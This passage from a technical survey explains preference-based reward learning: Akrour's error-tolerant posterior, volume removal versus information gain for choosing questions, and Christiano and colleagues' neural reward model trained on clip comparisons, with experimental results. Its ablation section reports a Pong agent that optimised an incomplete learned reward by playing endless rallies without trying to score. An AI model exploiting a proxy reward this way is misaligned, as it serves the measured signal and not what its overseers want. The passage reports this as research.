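= 1/2 + (z / 2M) × (1 + log(M/z))

The logarithm is natural. For negative margins, |z| replaces z inside the logarithm, and when |z| exceeds M, the answer is certain. A margin of 0.25 with M = 1 gives 0.5 + 0.125 × (1 + 1.386), or about 0.80. With M = 0.5, the same margin gives 0.5 + 0.25 × (1 + 0.693), or about 0.92.

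| Margin z | M = 1 | M = 0.5 | M = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.92 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Akrour and colleagues prefer this curve to the probit because M is in the same units as the utility, so a designer can set M to the smallest utility difference that nobody could misjudge.

The posterior multiplies one such factor per answer, so each answer has its own δ. A single hidden δ for the whole session would learn faster from a steady labeller, but one large mistake could distort the posterior much more. Take M = 1 and a labeller who answers 20 questions correctly at a margin of 0.3 and gets one wrong at a margin of 0.6. Suppose a rival utility agrees with all 21 answers, each at a margin of 0.3. With a single δ, the mistake is possible under the true utility only if δ is above 0.6. Each of the other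 20 answers then had at most a 75% chance of being correct, whereas the rival can fit all 21 with a small δ. The rival's likelihood is about 14,000 times as high. With a separate δ for each answer, the mistake multiplies the true utility's likelihood by only one small factor, and the rival's likelihood is about 18 times as high. Two more correct answers at a margin of 0.3 would make the true utility more likely than the rival, if the rival predicts the opposite answers at the same margin.

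Drawing a new δ for each answer also allows for a labeller who changes their mind, or for several labellers in one session. But the model gives an error at a margin of M or more zero probability, so a single such error permanently rules out the true utility. This cannot happen with the probit or Bradley-Terry model. The model also doesn't learn how reliable a particular labeller is, because it uses the same prior on δ for every answer and the designer fixes M.

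One version of the system let the labeller say that the new trajectory was neither better nor worse. The program recorded this as two opposite answers about the same pair. Their joint likelihood is highest when the margin is zero, so the posterior moves towards utilities that give both trajectories the same value.

### From the posterior to the next trajectory

The program represents the posterior by a large sample of weight vectors, 50,000 in the robot trial and 10,000 in the gridworld simulation. After each answer, it multiplies the importance of every vector by the probability of that answer under the vector. This takes one dot product per vector, whereas Wilson and colleagues' sampler has to rerun candidate policies in a simulator. The program then has the extra work of deriving a policy from the utility.

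To find the next trajectory, the program draws one weight vector from the posterior and uses ordinary reinforcement learning to find the best policy for it. It then averages all the weight vectors under which that policy beats u*, finds the best policy for the average, and repeats. Akrour and colleagues prove that no step lowers the expected utility of selection. The search can still stop at a local optimum, so the program restarts it from several draws.

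This search treats the next answer as error-free, although the posterior allows for errors in all the earlier ones. This simplification loses little, because an error matters little when the margin is small and rarely happens when the margin is large. The expected loss is largest at a margin of about 0.28M, where the labeller errs 18% of the time, which gives 0.28M × 0.18, or about M/20.

### Experiments

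| Task | Who answered | Comparisons needed | Steps per demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-puck, a small wheeled robot | The researchers | 5 | 80 |
| Gridworld, 25 states | A program that errs | About 30 | 300 |
| Nao, 13 states | Not stated | 10 | 10 |
| Nao, 20 states | Not stated | 24 | 10 |
| Cart-Pole | A program that errs | 2 | 3,000 |
| Bicycle | A program that errs | 15 | Up to 30,000 |

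The 2013 e-puck trial is the clearest test with people. The robot had to drive up to another robot whose lights were on, and the labeller answered by touching its front sensors for "better" or its back sensors for "worse". The robot reached the goal within five comparisons in all five runs. In one run, the labeller's third answer was wrong and favoured a trajectory that spent much less time at the goal. The weight for having nothing in sight rose above all the others and misdirected the robot, but the system recovered one comparison later. With only 16 states and five runs, the trial shows that recovery is possible but gives little evidence of how often to expect it.

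The gridworld simulation also dates from 2013, and the tests on Nao, Cart-Pole and Bicycle followed in 2014. In the gridworld, the agent moves between 25 squares and half of its moves fail. Akrour and colleagues attribute the relatively slow learning to the features, which record the time spent in each square but not which squares are neighbours. Learning that one square is good therefore gives no information about the square beside it.

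Nao is a humanoid robot 58 cm tall, and its task was to reach a target position such as a raised hand. In the larger version, the shortest route to the target takes ten actions, which is the length of the whole demonstration, so only a perfect trajectory reaches it. In the smaller version, five actions are enough. In their later slides *Learning with the human in the loop*, Sebag, Akrour and Schoenauer (2015) give 12 and 25 comparisons for the two versions instead of 10 and 24.

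Akrour and colleagues compare their query counts with those of Wilson and colleagues' method, which needs about 15 queries on Cart-Pole and 20 on Bicycle. They attribute the gain on Bicycle to inferring a utility over trajectories, which needs about a fifth as many parameters as Wilson and colleagues' policy. The choice of features also helps. Cart-Pole has only nine, each measuring the time spent near one combination of angle and speed, and one of these combinations is close to the balanced position. The program therefore has to learn little more than to give that feature the largest weight.

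Counting questions also understates how much labeller time Akrour and colleagues' method needs, because its demonstrations are much longer. Wilson and colleagues' 20 Bicycle queries each show two trajectories of 300 steps, or 12,000 steps in all, while a single successful ride in the 2014 experiment lasts 30,000. Early comparisons are short because riders who fall do so within 300 steps, but a person would still have to watch every good ride to the end. Akrour and colleagues' method avoids the need to choose informative start states but requires more viewing time from the labeller.

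### How distrust causes errors

In 2013, Akrour and colleagues first varied the labeller's true M in the gridworld separately from the M that the learning program assumed. They gave the simulated labeller a true M of 0.25, 0.5 or 1, where a higher value means more errors, and had the program assume a value at least as high. Learning speed depended mainly on the true M and less on the assumed one. But the labeller made more mistakes when the program underestimated the labeller's competence.

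The labeller was a few lines of code, so discouragement cannot explain a change in its error rate. That rate depends on its own M and on the margins of the questions it receives, so the questions must have changed. With a true M of 0.25, the labeller errs 24% of the time at a margin of 0.05, 12% at 0.1 and never above 0.25.

They changed because a program that assumes a less reliable labeller, meaning a higher M, learns less from each answer. Consider two utilities that assign a pair margins of 0.25 and −0.25. If the program assumes M = 1, one answer shifts the odds between them by a factor of about 4. If it assumes M = 0.5, the factor is about 12. The posterior therefore stays spread out for longer with a higher M. Sebag and colleagues explain that the learned utility is then smoother, and that the program more often shows pairs with a small margin. The labeller errs on these pairs, which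 slows the learning further. With a lower assumed M, the program soon finds better trajectories, the differences become easier to see and the error rate falls. The start of a session matters most, since the first trajectories are all poor and hard to tell apart.

Sebag and colleagues report that, in the short run, a program that trusts a mildly incompetent labeller does better than one that distrusts a more competent labeller. Over the whole run, however, the program converged faster with a distrusted labeller whose true M was 0.25 than with a trusted one whose true M was 0.5.

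Sebag and colleagues sum up the lesson for the robot as "a bit of care is helpful; not too much". The experiments don't justify unlimited trust in the labeller, because they never tested too much trust, which would mean assuming a lower M than the labeller's true value. The formula suggests that setting M too low could be worse than setting it too high, because a single error above the assumed M would rule out the true utility.

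Competence here means only that the labeller's preferences are consistent. Akrour and colleagues point out that the machine cannot distinguish a labeller whose preferences serve their goal from one whose preferences merely agree with each other. Someone who wants the Nao robot to raise its hand, but judges every clip by how steadily it stands, gives perfectly consistent answers. The posterior will concentrate on utilities that reward steadiness, and the answers will not lower the labeller's estimated competence.

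Akrour returned more than a decade later to the mistakes people make when comparing similar trajectories. Driss, Davey and Akrour (2026), in *PB²*, find that existing methods perform substantially worse when evaluators make such mistakes. They train a varied population of agents instead of a single one, so that the program can choose pairs of trajectories that a person can easily tell apart.

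## Choosing questions a person can answer: robot reward learning, 2017 to 2020

In Akrour and colleagues' gridworld, the labeller made more mistakes on pairs with small margins, but the selection rule did not avoid such pairs. The same problem arose in research on cars and robot arms. *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) introduced a rule called volume removal, which can select pairs that people can hardly tell apart. Two years later, a group that included Sadigh replaced it with a rule that accounts for how hard a question is to answer.

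### Learning how a car should drive

Sadigh and colleagues wanted to learn how a person would like their car to drive. Demonstrations are a poor source for this because people can only show how they drive themselves, as Sadigh (2017) points out in *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*. Like Wirth and colleagues' method, theirs scores a trajectory as w·ψ(A), a weighted sum of features chosen by the designer. The driving task has five features: closeness to the edge of the road, position within the lane, speed relative to the limit, heading along the road, and closeness to another car.

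Each question has a scenario and two trajectories for the labeller's car. The scenario fixes the starting positions and everything the other car does, so the trajectories differ only in how the labeller's car drives. The response model is Bradley-Terry with a noise scale of 1 and a score difference of w·x, where x = ψ(A) − ψ(B).

The prior is uniform over all weight vectors of length at most 1. Sadigh justifies the limit by noting that the scale of w doesn't affect which trajectory is better. However, scale does affect the probability of each answer, because if two weight vectors point the same way, the longer one implies fewer mistakes. When x has length 1, no permitted vector gives either answer a probability above 73%. The designer's scaling of the features therefore limits how reliable the labeller can be under the model.

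### Volume removal

An answer multiplies the density at each weight vector by the probability of that answer under that vector. If the program doesn't rescale the result, the total volume under the density shrinks from 1 to the average probability of the answer. An answer of A removes a volume of 1 − P(A), which is the probability of the other answer. Volume removal selects the question for which the smaller of the two possible removals is largest, which is the question whose average prediction is closest to 50%.

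The average is over weight vectors drawn with an adaptive Metropolis algorithm. Like Wilson and colleagues' sampler, it proposes moves and accepts or rejects them, but its moves are random steps that don't use the slope of the density. The probability of accepting a move depends only on the ratio of the density at the proposed point to the density at the current point, so the density doesn't need to be normalized. The sampler adjusts its step size as it runs.

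Sampling works best when it starts near the peak of the density, but finding the peak takes a separate optimisation. Sadigh and colleagues avoid that step by replacing the Bradley-Terry factor with min(1, exp(w·x)) for an answer in favour of A. This factor is 1 for weights consistent with the answer and falls exponentially for weights that are not. The zero vector always has the highest possible density, so the sampler can start there.

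If the labeller gives two opposite answers about the same pair, the simplified factors multiply to exp(−|w·x|), and the posterior moves towards weights that score both trajectories equally. A weight vector that scores them 1 apart keeps 37% of the density of one that scores them equally. It would keep 79% under the exact Bradley-Terry formula, so a contradiction is much stronger evidence of a tie under the simplified one.

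The program then synthesises its questions, which gives it a far wider choice than a fixed list of trajectories would. The predicted probabilities vary smoothly with x, and x varies smoothly with the starting positions and the cars' controls. The program can therefore follow the gradient back through the equations of motion and adjust the steering and acceleration until no small change would make the question remove more volume.

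Choosing one question at a time is greedy, since it ignores what later questions could do. The volume a question can remove tends to shrink as answers come in, and Sadigh uses these diminishing returns to prove that the greedy program removes at least 1 − ε times as much volume as the best adaptive strategy if it asks ln(1/ε) times as many questions. With three times as many questions, it removes at least 95% as much. The proof ignores sampling errors and assumes that the program finds the best question each time, which gradient search doesn't guarantee.

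In the driving simulation, an ideal labeller who knew the true weights answered the questions. Sadigh and colleagues measured learning by the average cosine of the angle between sampled and true weights, which starts at 0 and reaches 1 when they point the same way. They compared the method with two baselines:

- **No active selection.** The program draws a random scenario and two weight vectors from the posterior, and shows the best trajectory under each, much like Wilson and colleagues' query by disagreement without its threshold.
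- **No synthesis.** The program applies volume removal to a fixed sample of questions.

The full method beat both, with t statistics of 122 and 35 on 2,000 paired measurements. After 200 questions, the posterior was close to the true weights. The t statistics show that the lead was consistent, but not how large it was. In a further test, the program could pick any feature difference, even one that no car could produce. Synthesis then had no advantage over the fixed sample, which suggests that it helps mainly because feasible driving trajectories are hard to find by sampling.

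In the user study, which was smaller in scope, each person answered 10 questions, and learning started from a reference distribution over the weights instead of the uniform prior. They then used a seven-point scale to rate trajectories produced by the learned weights, a slightly altered version and a heavily altered version. They preferred the trajectory from the learned weights, but most people's learned weights were very similar, so the study doesn't show that the method can personalise a car. Sadigh attributes the similarity to the features and the simulator, but starting from the same distribution and asking only 10 questions may also have left the weights little room to diverge.

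### Why two identical trajectories are an optimal question

Volume removal has a flaw that Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, demonstrate with a short proof. Let p be the average probability of answer A over the sampled weight vectors. Answer A comes with probability p and removes a volume of 1 − p, and answer B comes with probability 1 − p and removes p. The expected volume removed is

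2p(1 − p) = 1 − [ p² + (1 − p)² ]

so the rule minimises the sum of the squared average probabilities. That sum can be rewritten as

p² + (1 − p)² = 1/2 + 2(p − 1/2)²

It is smallest when p = 1/2. If A and B are the same trajectory, x is zero and every weight vector gives each answer a probability of 1/2, so p = 1/2. A choice between two identical trajectories therefore gets the highest possible score.

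(The published proof squares each weight vector's probability before averaging. The sampled objective averages first, as the argument requires.)

The flaw also means that a program could meet the guarantee in full without learning anything. Any answer about two identical trajectories removes half the remaining volume, which is the most that any question is certain to remove. But the answer reduces the density by the same factor everywhere, so the posterior is unchanged after rescaling.

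Bıyık and colleagues conclude that volume removal works in practice because its search gets stuck in local optima before it reaches the useless question. Even then, the questions can be very hard to answer. Suppose a robot is learning how fast to reach for a plate, and any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is equally likely to be right. With volume removal, the labeller may have to choose between 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second. A correct answer would rule out half the speeds, but nobody can see the difference between the two.

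### Information gain

Bıyık and colleagues choose the question that is expected to reduce the entropy of the posterior the most. Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. For an answer with probability p it is

h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

which is 1 bit at p = 1/2 and 0 when the answer is certain. Computing the entropy of a distribution over weight vectors is hard, but information is symmetric: an answer tells as much about the weights as the weights would tell about the answer. The expected reduction is therefore

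information gain = h( average of P(A | w) ) − average of h( P(A | w) )

The first term is the program's uncertainty about what the labeller will say. The second is the labeller's own uncertainty, which would remain even if the program knew the weights. A good question has a high first term and a low second one. Both terms use the same sampled probabilities as volume removal, so computing them takes about the same effort.

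In each question below, the average probability of A is 50%, and volume removal gives all four the same score.

| What the weight vectors predict | Program's uncertainty | Labeller's uncertainty | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All give A 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Half give A 73%, half 27% | 1 bit | 0.84 bits | 0.16 bits |
| Half give A 95%, half 5% | 1 bit | 0.28 bits | 0.72 bits |
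| Half are certain of A, half of B | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |

Bıyık and colleagues use the first and last rows as their example. The middle rows show the Bradley-Terry model's results when the two halves disagree by score differences of 1 and 3 in opposite directions. Wilson and colleagues' expected belief change would also score the first question zero.

The response model predicts the labeller's uncertainty, and Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on that model's accuracy. If two trajectories differ greatly in score but look the same from the camera's position, the formula counts the question as easy.

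### "About Equal" and when to stop

A labeller who has to choose between two nearly equal trajectories can only guess. Bıyık and colleagues therefore add an "About Equal" button, and a parameter δ for the minimum difference that the labeller can perceive. If d is the difference in score between A and B, the response model becomes

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ − d))

P(B) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ + d))

P(About Equal) = (exp(2δ) − 1) × P(A) × P(B)

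This is the same as adding logistic noise to d and letting the labeller choose a side only if the noisy difference exceeds δ. At δ = 0, the third probability is zero and the model reduces to ordinary Bradley-Terry. At δ = 1, the value Bıyık and colleagues use, the probabilities are as follows.

| Score difference d | Picks A | Picks B | About Equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.38 |
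| 3 | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.10 |

At a difference of 1, the "About Equal" button reduces how often the labeller wrongly picks B from 27% to 12%. An "About Equal" answer is also evidence that d is small. When δ is close to zero, this answer changes the posterior in the same way as two opposite answers, which is how Akrour and colleagues recorded ties.

At δ = 1, the button also stops identical trajectories from being the optimal question under volume removal. A question with three possible answers removes the most volume when each answer has an average probability of one third, and identical trajectories don't meet that condition. They do meet it at δ = ln 2, or about 0.69, so they are optimal again there. Information gain avoids this problem at every δ because its value for identical trajectories is always zero.

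The program can infer δ along with the weights, so δ doesn't have to be supplied in advance. Bıyık and colleagues tested this on 100 simulated labellers with values of δ between 0 and 2. Supplying δ helped, but even when the program had to infer it, the program learned faster with the button than without.

Questions also take up the labeller's time. Bıyık and colleagues assign each question a penalty for this, subtract it from the information gain, and stop when the result is negative for every remaining question. Their proof again uses diminishing returns. A series of questions can't yield more information than the sum of what each would yield if asked now, so if every question's result is negative now, the result for any series must be negative too.

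The proof applies to a series of questions fixed in advance. When the program can adapt, a question that isn't worth the labeller's time on its own may still be worth asking if it helps the program choose the next one. Someone also has to express the labeller's time in bits. Bıyık and colleagues chose this figure using 100 simulated labellers, so that a question's net value reached zero at about the time the learned weights stopped improving. They then tested the stopping rule on 100 other simulated labellers, and it stopped close to the best moment in all four tasks.

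### Simulations and the Fetch study

The four tasks were an abstract linear system, the driving task, a robot tossing an object into baskets, and Fetch, a one-armed mobile robot, reaching past obstacles. To save time, the program chose from 500,000 random questions instead of synthesising each one. In every task, choosing questions by information gain brought the learned weights closer to the true ones with fewer questions, with and without the "About Equal" button. The simulated labellers also made fewer mistakes per session on average.

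| Task | Volume removal | Information gain | Volume removal with button | Information gain with button |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 6.0 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 1.1 |
| Driving | 5.3 | 3.5 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| Tossing | 5.6 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| Fetch | 5.1 | 3.5 | 2.1 | 1.6 |

The simulated labellers follow the response model exactly, so the table can't show whether people find the same questions easy. To test this, Bıyık and colleagues recruited 15 people for the driving and tossing simulations and 12 for a physical Fetch robot. Each person answered 15 questions from each rule in random order, without the button, and rated how easy each one was. People found the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks. In the driving and tossing tasks, they also reported significantly fewer pairs they couldn't tell apart.

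At the end of those two tasks, people watched one trajectory optimised for each set of learned weights and preferred the one from information gain. Bıyık and colleagues left this comparison out for Fetch because optimising its trajectories would have taken too long. The physical robot experiment therefore provides evidence that the questions were easier, but not that the resulting behaviour was better. All participants had also ranked the features in plain words beforehand, to make their answers more consistent. This may have made them more likely to judge trajectories feature by feature, as the model assumes.

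### Uncertainty that doesn't affect behaviour

Volume removal and information gain both aim to reduce uncertainty about the reward function, as *A Generalized Acquisition Function* (2024) points out. Some of that uncertainty makes no difference to what the robot does. Suppose a delivery robot scores routes by length and number of stairs, and in its building one route is both the shortest and the only one without stairs. The robot will take that route however the labeller weighs metres against stairs, but information gain can still keep selecting questions about the exact trade-off.

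The 2024 method instead lets the designer define when two reward functions count as equivalent, such as when they rank behaviours in the same order. It then selects questions that distinguish only between non-equivalent reward functions. The right definition depends on where the robot will work, since the trade-off between metres and stairs may decide the route in another building. Akrour and colleagues' expected utility of selection already partly ignored differences between equivalent reward functions, because it values a question by the trajectory the agent can keep afterwards. *APReL* (2021), a software library that collects these selection rules, includes two more that focus on behaviour. One uses regret, the loss from acting on the wrong reward function, and the other uses Thompson sampling, which acts on reward functions drawn from the posterior. Both need fewer answers when the goal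 is to find the best trajectory rather than the reward function behind it.

A program can also change the environment in which trajectories are compared. Sadigh and colleagues' program already chose the starting positions and the other car's actions. CRED, a 2025 method whose name stands for counterfactual reasoning and environment design, changes the surroundings too. It draws several reward functions from the posterior, works out the best trajectory under each, and looks for an environment in which comparing those trajectories would be informative. For the delivery robot, this could be an imagined building in which the shortest route has the most stairs. The labeller's answer then shows how they weigh distance against stairs, which comparisons in the real building would not have shown. This is useful if the robot will later work elsewhere.

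### Rewards that are not weighted sums

A weighted sum can reward more or less speed, but it can't favour a medium speed unless the designer supplies a feature for it. Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020) remove this restriction in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* by scoring a trajectory as f(ψ(A)), where f can be almost any smooth function of the features.

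The prior on f is a Gaussian process, which treats the scores of any set of trajectories as jointly normal. The designer chooses the correlation between scores. Here it falls as the squared distance between the trajectories' features grows, so an answer about one trajectory also shifts the estimated scores of similar ones. Only differences in score affect the answers, so the model sets f to zero at one arbitrary point. The response model is the probit with noise on each score, and the program again selects questions by information gain.

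In simulations with a quadratic true reward, the Gaussian process predicted new answers better than the linear model. When the true reward was linear, the linear model learned faster, but the Gaussian process caught up.

Ten people then taught a Fetch robot a form of mini-golf with eight targets. Each person privately gave the targets scores from 2 to 9. The robot had no information about where the targets were, and its only features were the speed and angle of the shot. Each person answered 15 questions for each method. Bıyık and colleagues tested the predictions on five more random questions per person, and participants rated each method's best shot from 1 to 9.

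| Method | Correct predictions | Rating of the final shot |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, selected questions | 74% | 6.9 |
| Gaussian process, random questions | 62% | 5.1 |
| Linear reward, selected questions | 62% | 3.4 |

The task puts the linear model at a disadvantage by design, because the shot that model scores highest is always near a corner of the range of speeds and angles, whatever the person prefers. A designer who knew where the targets were could have fixed this by adding the distance to each target as a feature. The comparison between selected and random questions is fairer because both use the same model. Selecting the questions raised both the accuracy and the rating.

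The Gaussian process makes features easier to design but still needs them. Its computations become heavy as the number of features grows, and Bıyık and colleagues consider it unrealistic to replace the features with the raw trajectory.

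## A neural network fitted to comparisons: Christiano and colleagues, 2017

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind trained a neural network to predict reward directly from what the agent observes, such as the pixels of an Atari game, rather than from the hand-designed features that robot reward learning still needed. They fitted the network to people's choices between short video clips. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then used the predictions as its reward. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) named the approach reward modeling in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, and described it as learning what to achieve separately from learning how to achieve it.

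### Three processes at once

The system runs three processes side by side.

1. The policy acts in the environment, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to increase the predicted reward.
2. The program cuts clips of 1 to 2 seconds from the resulting trajectories and sends pairs of them to a labeller.
3. The program refits the reward model to the answers collected so far.

The policy's reward therefore changes while the policy is learning. Christiano and colleagues chose policy gradient algorithms, which improve a policy in small steps and had already worked with changing rewards. On the robot tasks they also added a bonus for varied actions, because the algorithm they used there can explore too little when the reward keeps changing.

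The questions come fastest at the start. On the robot tasks, a quarter of the comparisons show an untrained policy's behaviour, and the rate of questions then falls, reaching half its initial value after two million time steps. The early answers give the policy a usable initial reward, and later answers correct the reward model as the agent reaches new situations.

### From answers to a reward

The reward model r̂ assigns a number to each observation and action, and a clip's score is the sum of these numbers. The response model is Bradley-Terry with a noise scale of 1:

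P(A preferred to B) = exp(Σ r̂(A)) / ( exp(Σ r̂(A)) + exp(Σ r̂(B)) )

The sum is a partial return, since it ignores whatever follows the clip. The instructions asked labellers to judge in the same way, considering only the events in the clip and not how the agent had got there. (Later research tests whether people judge clips by partial return or by regret.)

Labellers can choose either clip, "tie" or "can't tell". The program discards the pair after "can't tell" and otherwise records a weight μ for each clip: 1 for the preferred clip and 0 for the other, or 1/2 each for a tie. It then minimises the cross-entropy loss:

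loss = −Σ [ μ(A) log P(A preferred to B) + μ(B) log P(B preferred to A) ]

When the choices are clear, this is a maximum-likelihood fit. A tie counts as half an answer for each side, so its loss is lowest when the two sums are equal. Akrour and colleagues also recorded a tie as two opposite answers, but gave each full weight.

The network learns which steps in a clip matter only over many comparisons, because each answer applies to the whole clip. If the labeller picks A, fitting pushes up the reward of every step in A and pushes down the reward of every step in B, all with the same strength, 1 − P(A preferred to B). In Pong, frames of the ball crossing the middle of the table appear in preferred and rejected clips alike, so the pushes on them largely cancel. But frames of the ball passing the opponent's paddle appear mostly in preferred clips, so their reward rises.

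### Departures from a plain fit

The Bradley-Terry formula predicts almost no errors on obvious pairs. Christiano and colleagues thought that people make some mistakes at a constant rate, however large the difference, so they assumed a 10% chance that the labeller answers at random:

P′(A preferred to B) = 0.9 × P(A preferred to B) + 0.05

The predicted error rate is now at least 5%. The table shows the effect when an answer contradicts the reward model. The pull is the slope of the loss, which determines how strongly the answer changes the difference between the two scores.

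| Predicted lead of the rejected clip | Loss, plain | Pull, plain | Loss, 10% random | Pull, 10% random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 0.73 | 1.2 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 0.95 | 2.4 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 1.00 | 3.0 | 0.001 |

In the plain fit, the most surprising answers change the reward model most. With the 10% assumption, an answer that contradicts a lead of 10 has almost no effect. This is sensible if the labeller pressed the wrong key, but it also means that correct answers do little to fix a reward model that is confidently wrong.

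The assumption also changes how contradictions affect the fit. If a labeller gives opposite answers about the same pair, equal scores still fit best, but a difference of 10 has 19% of the likelihood of equal scores, compared with about 0.02% in the plain model. The fitted scores can therefore stay far apart, with one of the answers explained as a slip, whereas in Wilson and colleagues' probit model the contradiction would be strong evidence that the pair is close. The 10% is a fixed guess, and the program doesn't adjust it to the labeller.

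The other departures concern the network. The program trains three predictors, each on its own bootstrap sample, which is as large as the full set of answers but drawn with replacement, so some answers repeat and others are left out. Training penalises large network weights. The program sets aside about 37% of the answers for each predictor and adjusts the penalty to keep the loss on them between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss. A much higher ratio would suggest that the network was memorising answers. In some domains, the program also applies dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training.

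The program then rescales each predictor's rewards to a mean of zero and a fixed spread, and averages the three. It can set the mean to zero because the two clips in a pair are equally long, so adding a constant to every step's reward doesn't change any prediction. The constant could still change the agent's behaviour in a task that ends when the robot falls, because a positive reward on every step would encourage it to stay upright. Christiano and colleagues removed such endings, since they would have given the agent information about the task that didn't come from the labeller.

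Some of these parts stand in for a posterior. A fixed penalty on squared weights is equivalent to a normal prior, so each predictor resembles a MAP estimate, although here the strength of the prior changes during training. Bootstrapping makes the predictors differ where few answers constrain them, as samples from a posterior would. But three networks of the same design can make the same mistake, and then their agreement is misleading. Zhou and Biyik (2026) note in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* that ensembles like this one are not strictly Bayesian in motivation.

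The average also doesn't reflect the predictors' uncertainty, so the policy receives the same reward whether they all give 0.5 or give 0, 0.5 and 1. On Atari, the program trains the predictors on only the latest 3,000 answers so that new ones carry enough weight, whereas a posterior would use all of them.

### Asking where the predictors disagree

The three predictors also determine which pairs the labeller sees. The program draws ten times as many candidate pairs as it needs, uses each predictor to predict the labeller's choice, and sends the pairs on which the predictions vary most. *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (2021) gives this variance as p(1 − p), where p is the fraction of predictors that favour A. With three predictors, the variance is 0 if they all agree and 2/9 if they split two to one. Information gain, the criterion that Bıyık and colleagues later used, can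 rank the same pairs very differently.

| Predicted probability of A | Variance of the votes | Information gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.49, 0.51, 0.51 | 0.22 | Less than 0.001 bits |
| 0.05, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.22 | 0.65 bits |
| 0.55, 0.75, 0.97 | 0 | 0.13 bits |

In the first row, all three predictors give a probability close to one half, so an answer would provide almost no information, yet the pair gets the same score as the one in the second row. Using the variance of the probabilities instead of the votes would distinguish the two. Christiano and colleagues called their rule a crude approximation and would have preferred to choose questions by the expected value of the information in the answer, as Akrour and colleagues did in *APRIL*.

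### Robots, games and a backflip

Christiano and colleagues first tested the method on tasks with a known reward, which they hid from the agent and used only to measure its performance. In the Atari games, they also blacked out the on-screen score. For comparison, they trained some agents on the true reward and others on answers from a simulated labeller that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward.

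| Task | Human answers | Who answered |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robot tasks | 700 per task | Contractors, and one of the researchers on two tasks |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 per game | Contractors |
| Backflip by a one-legged robot | 900 | The researchers |
| Running on one leg, for a two-legged robot | 800 | The researchers |
| Staying level with other cars in a racing game | About 1,300 | The researchers |

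The contractors took 3 to 5 seconds per answer on average, so each experiment needed between half an hour and five hours of their time. With 5,000 answers, labour at the US minimum wage cost about $36 and computing about $25.

On the robot tasks, agents trained on 700 answers did nearly as well as those trained on the true reward. With 1,400 simulated answers, they did slightly better. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the fitted reward made learning easier because it also rewarded behaviour that usually leads to success. A human answer was usually at least half as useful as a simulated one, and at most equally useful. On a four-legged robot, however, human answers clearly beat simulated ones, because contractors had been told to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright.

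Those instructions were quite specific. For the one-legged robot, contractors had to prefer the clip in which the robot's centre moved further to the right, and to use height as a tiebreaker. These experiments therefore show that people can convey a goal through comparisons once someone has put it into words, but they are weaker evidence that people can do so when nobody has spelled the goal out.

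The Atari results were more mixed. With 3,300 simulated answers, the agents matched or came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on Pong and BeamRider. On Breakout and Space Invaders, they improved a lot but never matched it. Agents trained on human answers did about as well as, or slightly worse than, agents trained on the same number of simulated answers, and often did about as well as agents trained on 40% fewer. Possible reasons for the shortfall include labelling mistakes, disagreement between contractors, and bursts of labelling that covered some stages of training better than others.

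In the game Q\*bert, the agent trained on human answers never completed the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, the agent trained on human answers did better than the one trained on the true reward. An agent exploring at random rarely overtakes another car, but the contractors also rewarded progress towards overtaking. Each result from human answers comes from a single run, while the others average three runs on Atari and five on the robots, so the difference on any one game could be due to chance.

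The last three tasks in the table had no reward function. The one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time, from less than an hour of answers. It gathered about 70 hours of simulated experience in the process, according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017). The researchers also spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand, which worked but produced a less elegant flip in their own judgement. Comparisons are useful for this task because a backflip is much easier to recognise than to define.

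### Removing one part at a time

Christiano and colleagues then removed or replaced parts of the method, using 700 simulated answers per robot task and 5,500 per game.

The clearest failure came from collecting all the answers at the start of training. On Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but didn't try to win them, so it played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. An untrained player loses nearly every point, so the early clips presumably showed many lost points and very few won. The reward model had learned only part of the goal, and the agent optimised that part. If the questions had continued throughout training, a labeller would have seen the long rallies and could have preferred clips in which the agent scored.

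Comparing single frames worked much worse than comparing clips on the robot tasks. Longer clips gave more information per answer but less per frame. People needed some time to understand even a very short clip, while for longer clips their answering time grew in proportion to clip length. Christiano and colleagues therefore tried to use the shortest clips for which answering time grew in proportion to length.

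Christiano and colleagues also trained the network to predict each clip's true total reward instead of fitting it to comparisons. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, where the size of the rewards varies a lot. On Atari, where the program reduced every reward to roughly its sign, neither method was consistently better.

Choosing questions by disagreement led to worse performance on some tasks than choosing them at random. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, dropped the ensemble because it didn't improve on random questions and slowed reward model training. In *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024), however, choosing by disagreement reliably led to better policies than the other selection methods compared with it.

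The number of answers already collected may explain some of this variation. In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023), choosing questions by disagreement worked better than choosing them at random on a simulated running task, and the advantage was largest when the program started with 50 answers. Probably 25 answers were too few to train a useful ensemble, while 100 were enough to train a good reward model without selecting questions. Zhou and Biyik tested three selection rules with five ways of representing uncertainty, on 12 tasks with 60 simulated answers each. Information gain was the only rule that did at least as well as random choice with all five.

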